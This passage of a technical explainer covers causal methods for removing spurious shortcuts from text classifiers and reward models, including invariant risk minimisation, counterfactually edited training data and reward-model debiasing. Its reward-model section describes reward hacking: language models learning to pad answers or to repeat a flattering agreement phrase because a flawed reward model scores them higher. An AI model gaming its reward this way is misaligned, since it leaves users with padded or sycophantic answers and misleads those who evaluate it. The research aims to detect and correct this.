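Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ (slope of Rₑ(w·f) at w = 1)²],

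where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e and w multiplies all of the model's outputs. The slope is zero if making the model slightly more or less confident would not reduce its loss in that environment.

Suppose the label is 1 or −1, the loss is squared error, and a shortcut word, also coded as 1 or −1, agrees with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The best weight for the word is 0.4 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from both gives a weight of 0.6. At that weight, the slope is 0.24 in the first environment and −0.24 in the second, so the penalty is positive. Only a weight of zero removes the penalty in both environments. If a word agrees with the label 75% of the time in both, its best weight is 0.5 in each, and the model can use that weight without a penalty.

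Earlier results for text were mixed. Koh and colleagues (2021) found no consistent advantage over ordinary training on WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts. Dranker and colleagues (2021) found little benefit on MNLI when they used its genres, such as fiction and telephone calls, as the environments. They found more benefit when they built environments that differed in a known bias.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested whether it matters how a shortcut becomes associated with the label. Using the classification of causes from Veitch and colleagues, they created three kinds of shortcut: those generated by the label, those that share a hidden cause with it, and those linked to it by selection. They used each kind in three datasets, which covered the helpfulness of book reviews, the topics of news articles, and film genres predicted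 from plot descriptions. They treated the text as the cause of the label in the first two datasets, and the label as the cause of the text in the third.

IRM was 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training on the shifted test data in all nine combinations, but 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on data like the training set. It therefore worked for both causal directions, but the film genres were equally common in every environment. Grunenwald and colleagues note that IRM needs stable class proportions when the label causes the text, which is also an assumption of Veitch and colleagues' guarantee.

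The experiment's design favoured IRM. The two training environments differed in exactly the association to be removed, and the test data reversed that association, so any reliance on the shortcut hurt test performance. The only trainable part was a linear layer on top of DistilBERT, a small encoder that was kept fixed. In further tests with actors' names, which carry some legitimate meaning, the strength of the penalty needed careful tuning.

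A diagram helps an engineer choose environments. If MNLI's annotators used negation to write contradictions in every genre, negation would predict contradiction equally well in fiction and telephone calls, and IRM would keep it as a feature. This may explain why genres made poor environments in Dranker and colleagues' experiments. An engineer whose diagram showed the annotators' use of negation as the source of the association would look for environments in which that use varied, such as groups of annotators given different instructions.

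When all the data come from a single environment, some methods rely on a more detailed diagram instead. *Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Robust Causal Representation Learning* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) considers a sentiment classifier trained on mostly positive reviews from Amazon and mostly negative ones from Yelp, which could learn to recognise the website. The paper's method compares the representations of each text before and after fine-tuning, and assumes that the part common to both contains the true causes of the label. It then uses a front-door adjustment, which estimates an effect through a mediator when nobody has recorded the confounder. In one test, an ordinary fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 93% to 49% when the spurious features changed, while the paper's method reached 58%. The improvement is small compared with the loss, and it depends on several assumptions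 about hidden variables that the training data can't verify.

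## Counterfactual training examples chosen from the diagram

When all the data come from a single source, an engineer can also break an unwanted association by adding texts that the source never produced. Each new text is an edited version of an existing one, and the edit can have either of two aims:

- **Label-changing edit:** the editor changes what the label depends on or records, such as the reviewer's opinion, and the label changes too.
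- **Label-preserving edit:** the editor changes a concept that should not matter, such as the film's genre, and the label stays the same.

Joshi and He (2021) explain in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that label-preserving edits keep a model from reacting too strongly to changes in a text, and label-changing edits keep it from reacting too weakly.

### One review, two edits

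Suppose a model predicts from a film review whether the reviewer liked the film. In the earlier diagram, Rating → Text ← Genre, a dashed line joins Rating and Genre because fans of romantic comedies may give high ratings to every film they see. One negative review reads, "A dreary horror film about a haunted lighthouse. I left before the end."

| | Original | Opinion changed | Genre changed |
|---|---|---|---|
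| Tone | Dreary | Thrilling | Dreary |
| Genre | Horror film | Horror film | Romantic comedy |
| Plot | A haunted lighthouse | A haunted lighthouse | A wedding at a lighthouse |
| Reviewer's behaviour | Left before the end | Stayed for the credits | Left before the end |
| Label | Negative | Positive | Negative |

When an editor changes a concept, everything it causes should change too. The opinion affects whether the reviewer stays, and the genre affects the plot. If the editor replaced only "dreary", the review would praise the film and then describe walking out, so readers might disagree about its label.

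Everything else should stay the same, including the hidden cause that the dashed line represents. Changing the genre to romantic comedy should not also make the reviewer a fan of romantic comedies. An editor who imitated typical reviews of romantic comedies would also copy their generous tone, so the old label would no longer fit.

To label an edited example, the editor follows the arrows from the edited concept. If no path leads to the label, the old label still applies. If one does, the editor needs a new label or must hold the mediators fixed. For example, in the helpfulness task, a more enthusiastic review may also be longer, in which case the old votes do not apply to it. If the editor only adds exclamation marks, and readers care only about length and detail, the old votes still apply.

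Both kinds of edit can remove the association between genre and label. Suppose 70 of 100 horror reviews and 30 of 100 romantic comedy reviews are negative. Reversing the opinion in every horror review adds 70 positive and 30 negative horror reviews, for a total of 100 of each. Changing every romantic comedy into a horror film also adds 70 positive and 30 negative horror reviews.

Someone must identify genre as a problem before making a label-preserving edit. The main advantage of a label-changing edit is that it breaks the label's association with everything the editor leaves alone, including features nobody has thought of, but this can also do harm.

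### Film reviews and sentence pairs edited by people

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit film reviews so that the opposite label fit. The workers had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Some changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic", and others put words of praise in sarcastic quotation marks. Each revision took about five minutes and cost $0.65.

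The table shows accuracy on original and revised reviews for a linear classifier that counts words and for BERT.

| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both sets | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

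The linear classifier trained on original reviews gave "horror" a negative weight and "romantic" a positive one. The workers kept these words when they reversed the opinions, so the words no longer predicted the label in the combined data. Training on the combined data lowered accuracy on original reviews by 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points compared with training on 3,400 original reviews.

A classifier could do well on revised reviews by learning the workers' editing habits. BERT could distinguish revised reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time, so the edits left detectable patterns. Tests on other kinds of text are therefore more informative. Kaushik and colleagues tested five classifiers on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. In 14 of 15 comparisons, training on the combined data gave better results than training on the same number of original reviews. BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews,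 for example, rose from 80.0% to 85.1%.

Two workers edited each review. On average, about a quarter of the words that either worker changed were changed by both, and the share was lower for longer reviews. Each worker's version therefore shows only some of the reasonable ways to change a review's label.

The workers also edited sentence pairs from SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, changing either the first sentence (the premise) or the second (the hypothesis) and leaving the other alone. BERT trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs correctly classified 44.6% of the pairs with revised premises. Trained on the same number of pairs, most of them edited, it correctly classified 64.6%, but its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell from 77.8% to 73.5%.

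### Why the edits might work

*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation based on a linear model. A hidden cause affects two features, x₁ and x₂, but only x₁ affects the label. In the film example, x₁ might be the words that express an opinion and x₂ the words that reveal the genre.

If x₁ is measured exactly, linear regression gives x₂ no weight. If the measurement is noisy, x₂ becomes useful because it carries information about the true value of x₁. Suppose every effect in the model equals 1, every other source of variation has variance 1, and the measurement noise has variance e. The regression weights are then

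- for x₁: 3/(3 + 2e)
- for x₂: e/(3 + 2e).

Without noise, the weights are 1 and 0. They are 0.6 and 0.2 when e is 1, and both are 0.33 when e is 3.

A network trained on limited data learns an imperfect representation of a review's words, which the paper treats as similar to measurement noise, even though the words themselves are observed exactly. Editing a review to change its label resembles an intervention on x₁. It cuts the link between x₁ and the hidden cause, so x₂ no longer carries information about x₁ and gets no weight, however noisy the measurement of x₁ is.

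When the label causes the text, ordinary training gives weight to both features even without measurement noise. An opinion does not fully determine a reviewer's words, so the genre provides extra evidence about the opinion. In this case, the editor simulates what the reviewer would have written with the opposite opinion.

If the explanation is right, noise in the words editors changed should hurt accuracy on new kinds of text, while noise in the other words should do less harm or even help. To test this, Kaushik and colleagues replaced words in the training reviews with random ones. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they replaced all the words of a given type.

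| Words replaced | Linear, film reviews | Linear, Yelp | BERT, film reviews | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words the editors changed | About −11 | −28.7 | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| All other words | About −10 | +1.5 | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The linear classifier behaved as predicted. BERT's accuracy on Yelp fell in both cases, but it fell much further when the edited words were missing, even though reviews contain far fewer of them than of other words. In a similar experiment on inference pairs, replacing the words that people had marked as important lowered accuracy much more than replacing the unmarked words. This is weaker evidence because most of the selected pairs had more marked words than unmarked ones.

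The same paper compared human edits with reviews reversed by the automatic methods of the time. On Amazon reviews, BERT reached 83.3% with human edits, 80.0% with the same number of original reviews and at most 78.4% with automatic edits. Those methods predate current language models, so the comparison is weak evidence of what machines can do now.

### When new examples work as well as edits

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on either the 8,300 original and edited inference pairs from the 2019 study or 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, then tested it on MNLI, which draws on more varied sources. The edited data gave no advantage over the ordinary data. Training on it worked better than training on the 1,700 original pairs alone, but adding 6,600 new ordinary pairs would have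 been just as useful.

They also cite evidence that editing a pair takes about as long as writing a new one, so a team with a fixed budget has no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data. Edited data is also less varied. The 8,300 pairs with edits contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary pairs.

RoBERTa did worse on one test after training with the edits than after training on the original 1,700 pairs alone. The test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which doesn't change the correct label.

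These results are compatible with the earlier gains on inference, because the earlier test pairs came from the same editing procedure as the training pairs. A model can learn to handle that kind of edit without getting better at inference in general.

### Features that the editors leave alone

Joshi and He explain how label-changing edits can make a model worse. In one of their examples, the premise describes a lady with two children who are eating pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. A worker changes "eating" to "drinking", and the label changes from entailment to contradiction. Every other word in the hypothesis now appears once with each label. A simple word-counting classifier trained on this pair would give those words, including "two", zero weight, so it would miss the contradiction if someone changed "two" to "three".

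The edit keeps the number of children fixed while the label changes, just as it does with a film's genre, so both appear irrelevant.

A linear model shows how much of the useful signal the edits must cover. Suppose all features are equally noisy, and the robust features, whose relationship with the label is stable, carry as much total signal as the spurious ones. The table gives each weight as a multiple of the feature's own signal. The error is the average squared difference between the model's output and an ideal model's output once the spurious features stop predicting the label.

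| Share of robust signal that edits cover | Weight on edited robust features | Weight on other robust features | Weight on spurious features | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | – | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 75% | 0.57 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.50 | – | 0 | 0 |

Edits that cover less than half of the robust signal do more harm than good in this model. Joshi and He put the threshold at about 77%, but their stated assumptions give 50%.

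They then sorted the human edits of SNLI by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 pairs, half of them edited. The table shows accuracy on pairs with different types of edit.

| Training pairs | Words replaced | Words inserted | Quantities changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
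| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |

Training on each type of edit improved accuracy on pairs of the same type and reduced it on the others. Edits that replaced whole phrases were an exception and did fairly well on several types, probably because replacing a phrase can involve most of the other changes. Accuracy on MNLI also rose when the training set contained more types of edit, with the number of examples held fixed.

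Edits can also strengthen an existing shortcut. Contradiction was already the most common label for hypotheses with a negation word, and it was even more common in the edited data. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary SNLI pairs and 55.7% after training on edited ones. This probably explains Huang and colleagues' poor result on negation. In the diagram, the editors' habits create a new path from the label to the word "not".

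Label-changing edits should therefore help most when examples are scarce and the features they leave unchanged no longer predict the label in the new data. In Joshi and He's experiments, edited SNLI pairs were better than ordinary ones only below about 2,000 examples. The edits also helped weaker models more. On MNLI, BERT scored about the same with edits as without (60.2% and 59.7%), while RoBERTa scored lower with them (70.0% and 73.8%).

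The film reviews met these conditions better than the inference pairs did. There were only 1,700 originals, and knowing film genres does little to help a model classify reviews of kitchen appliances. If the old texts were reviews of printed books and the new ones were reviews of audiobooks, the association between genre and opinion might still hold, and removing it would then bring no benefit.

One response is to allow larger edits, which can cover more features. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to write looser counterfactual versions of reviews, and in some settings these were better training data for sentiment classifiers than human edits. But a looser edit is more likely to change something that should have stayed fixed.

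### Rewriting a note as another doctor would have written it

Label-preserving edits suit cases like the wordy doctor described earlier, who also sees more severely depressed patients. An engineer can have each note rewritten as another doctor would have written it and keep the label. A classifier trained on both versions gains nothing by treating wordiness as a sign of depression.

The old label is valid only if it records the patient's condition. If it records the doctor's diagnosis, and doctors differ in how readily they diagnose depression, an arrow runs from Doctor to the label. A different doctor might then have written a different label as well as a different note.

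Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, apply this approach to clinical notes. They use auxiliary data to find suitable examples, which a language model follows when it writes the new versions. The choice of examples matters because a model that imitated the wordy doctor's typical notes would copy his patients' symptoms along with his style.

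They base the matching on difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes over time. Suppose some patients move from the wordy doctor to a colleague, and their notes become 90 words shorter. Over the same period, the notes of patients who stay with him become 10 words shorter as the patients recover. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, 80 of the 90 words are due to the doctor's style and 10 to recovery. A rewritten note should then be about 80 words shorter but keep all the symptoms.

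The paper also argues that rewriting needs less data than reweighting, in which the engineer gives more weight to rare combinations of doctor and diagnosis. Suppose there are 1,000 notes:

| Doctor | Depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Wordy | 450 | 50 |
| Concise | 50 | 450 |

To make the four groups count equally, the engineer must give each note in the small groups nine times the weight of a note in the large ones. The 100 notes in the small groups then make up half of the total weight. The effective sample size, usually calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is only 360 notes. It would be about 40 if the small groups had five notes each and the large ones 495.

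Rewriting provides every patient's note in both styles, so the classifier can learn about depression from all 1,000 patients at full weight. This advantage depends on accurate rewriting. More notes reduce the random error of reweighting, but they do not correct the errors introduced by a language model that routinely leaves out symptoms when it shortens a note. Feder, Wald and colleagues report that their method predicted diagnoses more accurately than baseline methods on notes that differed from the training data.

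### Inference pairs rewritten by a language model

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, automates label-changing edits for SNLI. The method first looks for pairs of neighbouring words in the hypothesis that predict a label. It scores a word pair w and a label l with

log(count of w with l) × log(P(l | w)/P(l)).

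The logarithm of the count keeps very common phrases from dominating the ranking. In SNLI, "nobody is" appears 1,784 times, always with the label "contradiction", so it scores about 8.3. "In the" appears far more often but predicts contradiction only 42% of the time, and scores about 2.4.

GPT-5-mini then edits the premise of each hypothesis that contains one of the highest-scoring phrases, so that a different label applies. In one example, the hypothesis is that some boys are outside, and the edited premise puts their trampoline indoors. The hypothesis stays fixed, so each phrase appears equally often with the old label and a new one. Two language models check each edit, and the method discards it unless both approve.

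The training data contained 14,631 original pairs with the suspect phrases, an edited version of each, and 29,262 other SNLI pairs that changed with every pass through the data. The classifier was the encoder ELECTRA-Small. Its consistency is the share of original pairs for which it classifies both the original and the edited version correctly.

| Training | Accuracy on SNLI | Accuracy on original and edited pairs | Consistency |
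|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Further training on suspect pairs and edits only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Further training that also includes other SNLI pairs | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

The figures for ordinary training imply that in nearly every failure, the model got one version right and the other wrong. A classifier that relied only on the hypothesis would make this kind of error, because it would give both versions the same label.

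The improvement is large, but the same procedure produced both the training and test edits. This was also true of the 2019 inference results, whose gains did not carry over to MNLI. Román Jaimes did not test the classifier on MNLI or HANS.

Another risk is that no edited pair is labelled neutral, because entailment becomes contradiction, contradiction becomes entailment, and neutral becomes one or the other. If GPT-5-mini's premises have a recognisable style, the classifier can learn that pairs in that style are never neutral. An engineer could check for such a style by training a second classifier to distinguish edited premises from original ones, as Kaushik and colleagues did with the reviews.

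The checking models also treat the premise as a complete description of the scene, so any person or object it does not mention counts as absent. This suits SNLI, whose premises are captions of photographs. In a news article, a person who goes unmentioned may still have been there, so a pair that counts as a contradiction under this rule could be neutral.

### Editing a text to test for a shortcut

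UNMASK, a system by Ravuru and Srivastava, searches for shortcuts and uses label-preserving edits to test whether a classifier depends on them. It does not use the edits as training examples. A language model proposed 625 patterns from MNLI, and removing faulty and duplicate ones left 172. Statistical tests and a final selection reduced these to ten.

Before editing anything, the system looks at texts that contain a pattern but do not have its associated label. If the classifier still predicts that label unusually often, the pattern goes on to the editing test:

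1. GPT-4o removes the pattern from a text while trying to keep the correct label the same.
2. A program checks that the pattern is gone.
3. Qwen3-32B, a model from a different developer, checks that the label still applies. If it does not, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
4. The system measures how much the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, averaged over the texts.

A pattern counts as a shortcut if this fall is statistically significant and larger than a set minimum, which was 3 percentage points in the MNLI tests.

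Removing word overlap lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points, depending on how the pattern defined overlap. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.9 points.

One pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, had the strongest statistical association with a label but failed the test for both BERT and RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava treat it as an association that neither model uses, but the test may have had too few examples to tell. The pattern appears in only about 1% of contradictions, and the estimated fall was 7.4 points, larger than for two patterns that passed for BERT.

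The average falls for the sentiment classifiers were less than one point, but this does not rule out shortcuts. To keep a review negative after removing "terrible", the editor must express the criticism in another way, so the test shows only that the classifier does not need that particular word. The classifier may still use such words when they are present, which is the difference between necessity and sufficiency described earlier.

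A pattern confirmed to influence a model's predictions is not necessarily a fault. In the test on online comments, removing derogatory terms such as "idiot" lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity the most, by 66.8 points. An insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic, so the designer still has to specify which of the confirmed patterns a model may use.

### Edits that change more than intended

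When a text contained several patterns, UNMASK normally removed them together, so the measured fall included the effects of all of them. For example, removing exclamations from online comments appeared to lower BERT's probability of toxicity by 24.3 points, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when the editor had to leave the other patterns in place.

An edit can also change the correct label by accident. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, six had done so. In the extreme case where each faulty edit lowered the classifier's probability by the full 100 points, a 6% error rate would add 6 points to the average fall, twice the 3-point minimum for counting a pattern as a shortcut. Faulty edits alone therefore could not explain a fall of 15 points, but they could explain most of a fall of 7.

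Side effects of editing can leave part of the original association in the training data. Suppose workers reverse the opinions in the 100 horror reviews from earlier, 70 of which are negative. In 14 of those 70, they also remove the word "horror" because it seems to clash with the new praise. The word then remains in 56 positive and 30 negative revised reviews. Adding the originals gives 86 positive and 100 negative reviews containing "horror", so 54% are negative, down from 70%.

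An engineer can detect this by counting how often each concept in the diagram appears with each label before and after editing. To find mistaken labels, someone has to read the edited texts without knowing the intended label. For CEBaB, five people rated every version of each review. In the 2019 study, three new workers judged each edited inference pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data.

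## Reward models for language models

Engineers also use edited texts and independence penalties to correct reward models, which help to train language models. A reward model is a text predictor that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another language model has marked the better one. Most reward models follow the Bradley-Terry formula,

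P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If the scores are 2 and 1, the first response should win with probability 0.73.

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N selection, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Engineers can also train a language model to produce high-scoring responses, either by reinforcement learning with algorithms such as PPO and GRPO, or by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs labelled by the reward model. Training can exploit any shortcut in the scores, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a reward model that slightly favours long answers can produce a language model that pads its answers.

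### The diagram of a preference

A diagram for preference data needs nodes for the prompt, the writer of the response (usually a language model), the response's quality, length, format and agreement with the user, and the rater's preference. Prompt and Writer have arrows into all four properties of the response, and Quality has an arrow into Preference. Raters judge finished responses, so the text causes the label. Length, Format and Agreement also have arrows into Preference if some raters reward an answer for looking thorough or for flattering the user.

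Format includes several properties that a program can count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers.

The diagram may also need a selection variable. One collection of 700,000 response pairs excludes pairs whose responses had similar ratings, so a pair's inclusion depends on the judgement the reward model learns to predict.

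### Two datasets in which longer responses win

Suppose each pair in a dataset has one response from a strong model and one from a weak model. Raters prefer the strong model's response 90% of the time and do not care about length. The strong model's response is the longer one in 75% of pairs, whichever response the raters prefer. The longer response therefore wins in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of pairs. Length and preference are associated because the model that wrote the response affects both its length and its quality, and raters prefer quality (Length ← Writer → Quality → Preference). Length is therefore only a confounded proxy for quality, and padding a response would not make raters like it more.

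In a second dataset, users ask for essays of 1,000 words and most responses are too short. Models that follow instructions well write longer essays, and raters prefer essays closer to the requested length. The longer essay again wins 70% of the time, but the path is now Instruction-following → Length → Preference. Length is a mediator, so cutting an essay to 300 words would make it worse.

A reward model that used only which response was longer would learn the same difference in score from both datasets, ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. However, the reward model should be invariant to length for the first dataset, while for the second it should use length when the prompt asks for it.

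Even in the first dataset, a marginal independence penalty would remove too much, as it could with the product comparisons in reviews. A reward model that perfectly recognised the strong model's answers would be invariant to length but would still score the longer response higher in 75% of pairs.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a similar case, in which a hidden variable affects both quality and length. The reward model has only a noisy measure of quality, so it also gives some weight to length. Adjusting statistically for length brings that weight close to zero, which is correct in the simulation, where length has no effect on preference, but would be wrong for the essays.

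### Measuring an effect by rewriting twice

Before correcting a reward model, an engineer can measure how much an attribute affects its scores. Comparing average scores for responses with and without the attribute would also capture the effects of anything correlated with it. Using a language model to rewrite responses to change the attribute may introduce other, unwanted changes.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, cancel such changes by rewriting twice. Write Re(y, 0) for a version of response y without the attribute and Re(y, 1) for a version with it. If y has the attribute, the estimated effect on the score R is

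R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

Both texts in this comparison have passed through the rewriter. For responses without the attribute, the method reverses the order of the two rewrites. It then averages the results.

To test the method, the experimenters added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect the score, but GPT-4o also corrected the errors whenever it rewrote a review. One review scored −7.6 in its original form, −5.6 after GPT-4o made it begin with a consonant, and −5.6 after GPT-4o restored the vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives a double-rewrite estimate of zero. As the experimenters added more errors, the average double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero and the other two estimates moved away from zero.

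For several leading reward models, double rewriting gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than comparing averages did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported "length bias" may come from how it was measured. They also found that a reward model designed to remove another model's length bias had improved less than it seemed, and might have started to penalise complexity.

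The proof that the method works assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and that they add to the score without interacting with the attribute. The first assumption may fail for length, because a rewriter has to drop details to shorten an answer and invent them to lengthen it. The estimate may therefore combine the effect of length with the effect of detail.

### Pairs made from other prompts

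Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, divide the causes of a preference into a contextual signal, which depends on the prompt and the responses, and artefacts, which depend on the responses alone. They prove that ordinary preference data cannot always show whether artefacts affect the preference, for example when the artefacts and the signal are perfectly correlated. Their method therefore adds pairs in which the two come apart:

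1. Take a prompt with its preferred and rejected responses.
2. Add the two responses from each of two other randomly chosen examples, for a total of six responses.
3. Pair each of the two original responses with each of the four borrowed ones, and label the original as the winner. This gives eight pairs.
4. Pair the borrowed responses with one another and label each pair a tie. This gives six pairs.
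5. Take a random half of the new pairs and keep those for which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability is wrong by at least 0.2.

Borrowed responses are as likely as the original ones to be long or contain bold type, so these features do not predict which response is preferred in the new pairs. In the original data, the preferred response was longer about 60% of the time. Adding 14 new pairs for each original pair would reduce this to about 51% before the last step. In the final data, preferred responses were slightly shorter on average than rejected ones, perhaps because the last step keeps pairs that the ordinary model got wrong by favoring the longer response.

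This division handles the essays correctly, because whether 1,000 words is the right length depends on the prompt. But the method also treats clear writing as an artefact, even though clear writing is good whatever the prompt. If a clear answer and a garbled one both answer the wrong question, the method counts them as a tie, so the reward model can learn to prefer the clear one only from the original pairs.

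### Edited answers and borrowed questions

Crome, the method of Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, specifies what should matter instead of what should not. Its diagram divides an answer into causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. The true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes. An engineer builds the training data in four steps:

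1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, lists the causal attributes.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these attributes better or worse, and the better version gets the label of winner.
3. The engineer takes pairs of answers, both original and edited, attaches an unrelated question to each pair and labels it a tie.
4. A filter keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is uncertain or wrong.

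The second step makes label-changing edits, which can introduce a new shortcut because an answer edited to be more complete is usually longer. The third step counteracts this by showing the same long and short answers with a question that neither addresses, and treating them as tied. The loss for a tied pair is −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where Δ is the difference between the scores. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

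The tied pairs are meant to teach the reward model to ignore spurious attributes, but the two answers can also differ in factuality or clarity. Pairing them with an unrelated question is supposed to make those differences irrelevant. Srivastava and colleagues also tried a more direct approach, rewriting the rejected answer to match the preferred one's content while keeping its own style. This did best on a test with reworded inputs, though the unrelated questions did best on the standard benchmark.

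### Results on ranking benchmarks

RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The table shows the percent accuracy of pairwise reward models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT. The first two columns of results come from Liu and colleagues, who trained on the 700,000 pairs. The other three come from Srivastava and colleagues, who retrained RRM as a baseline on a smaller dataset, UltraFeedback.

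| Category | Ordinary, 700,000 pairs | RRM, 700,000 pairs | Ordinary, UltraFeedback | RRM, UltraFeedback | Crome, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8 | 96.5 | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Hard chat | 51.5 | 65.6 | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 78.5 | 83.9 | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning | 94.6 | 90.6 | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Average | 80.6 | 84.2 | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |

RRM improved results on hard chat questions in both studies, but its effects on safety and reasoning changed sign between them. Its average gain fell from 3.5 points in the first study to 1.3 in the second. The second study is only a partly independent replication, because both teams worked mainly at Google DeepMind. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also describes pairing responses across prompts as effective.

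Crome's average advantage over RRM is large compared with the variation across three training runs. On reWordBench, which adds paraphrases, irrelevant text and similar changes, Crome scored 72.7%, against 64.7% for RRM and 60.0% for the ordinary model. However, with Bradley-Terry reward models built on the same language model, Crome scored 3.3 points below RRM on hard chat questions.

### Causal attributes listed by a language model

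Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that preference data alone cannot fully identify which features are causal and which are spurious, so the division has to come from another source. Crome gets it from a language model, which may have learned the same biases as the raters. If the language model lists "thoroughness" as a causal attribute and then pads answers to make them more thorough, the edited pairs will teach the reward model to prefer padding.

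Leaving an attribute off the list can also do harm. If the list omits whether an answer admits uncertainty, for example, the edits tend to keep that attribute fixed while the label changes. This makes the attribute look irrelevant, like the number of children in Joshi and He's example, and leaves the original pairs as the only evidence that it matters.

Srivastava and colleagues tested how much Crome depends on the language model by replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemma-3-27B-IT, which they describe as weaker. Crome still did better than RRM, but its advantage fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. They suggest that Crome's strength comes from its causal method and not just from the language model's knowledge. The result only partly supports this, since switching models removed at least half of the advantage.

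The replacement also changed two things, because the same model lists the attributes and rewrites the answers. A better test of the objection would keep the rewriter fixed and compare the model's list with a human-written list and a list containing deliberate mistakes.

The theory behind Crome does not remove this dependence. It shows that the error in the learned reward grows only slowly with the number of spurious attributes, but it assumes that the edits are perfect and that the causal attributes do not affect the spurious ones. Length often violates the second assumption, since a more complete answer usually needs more words.

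### An invariance penalty on the reward

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) require the engineer to name the spurious attribute. They then apply the MMD penalty described earlier to any dependence of the reward on it. When the attribute is length, they sort responses into bins by length and add up the distances between the score distributions of every pair of bins. The marginal version compares all responses together, while the conditional version makes the comparison separately within the preferred responses and within the rejected ones.

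They trained language models with PPO against these rewards, so the results include the effects of optimisation. In one experiment, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected response in the rest. They then generated 50 responses to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the marginal penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

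The data can explain why the conditional penalty did better. It was built so that 80% of the responses with the phrase were the preferred ones. An accurate reward model therefore violates the marginal condition but can satisfy the conditional one, as in the film example, where high ratings were more common in one genre.

The percentages are weaker evidence about flattery than they appear. The measure would not count a model that used the phrase in 49 of 50 responses. The prompts also had the user suggest the correct answer, so agreeing was accurate, whereas a test of sycophancy would need users who suggest wrong answers.

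The same team also filtered three sets of reviews so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The table averages their results over three concepts per dataset. Accuracy covers only reviews that mention the concept, and bias is the average size of the model's tendency to predict one sentiment when the concept is present.

| Dataset | Ordinary: accuracy, bias | Marginal: accuracy, bias | Conditional: accuracy, bias |
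|---|---|---|---|
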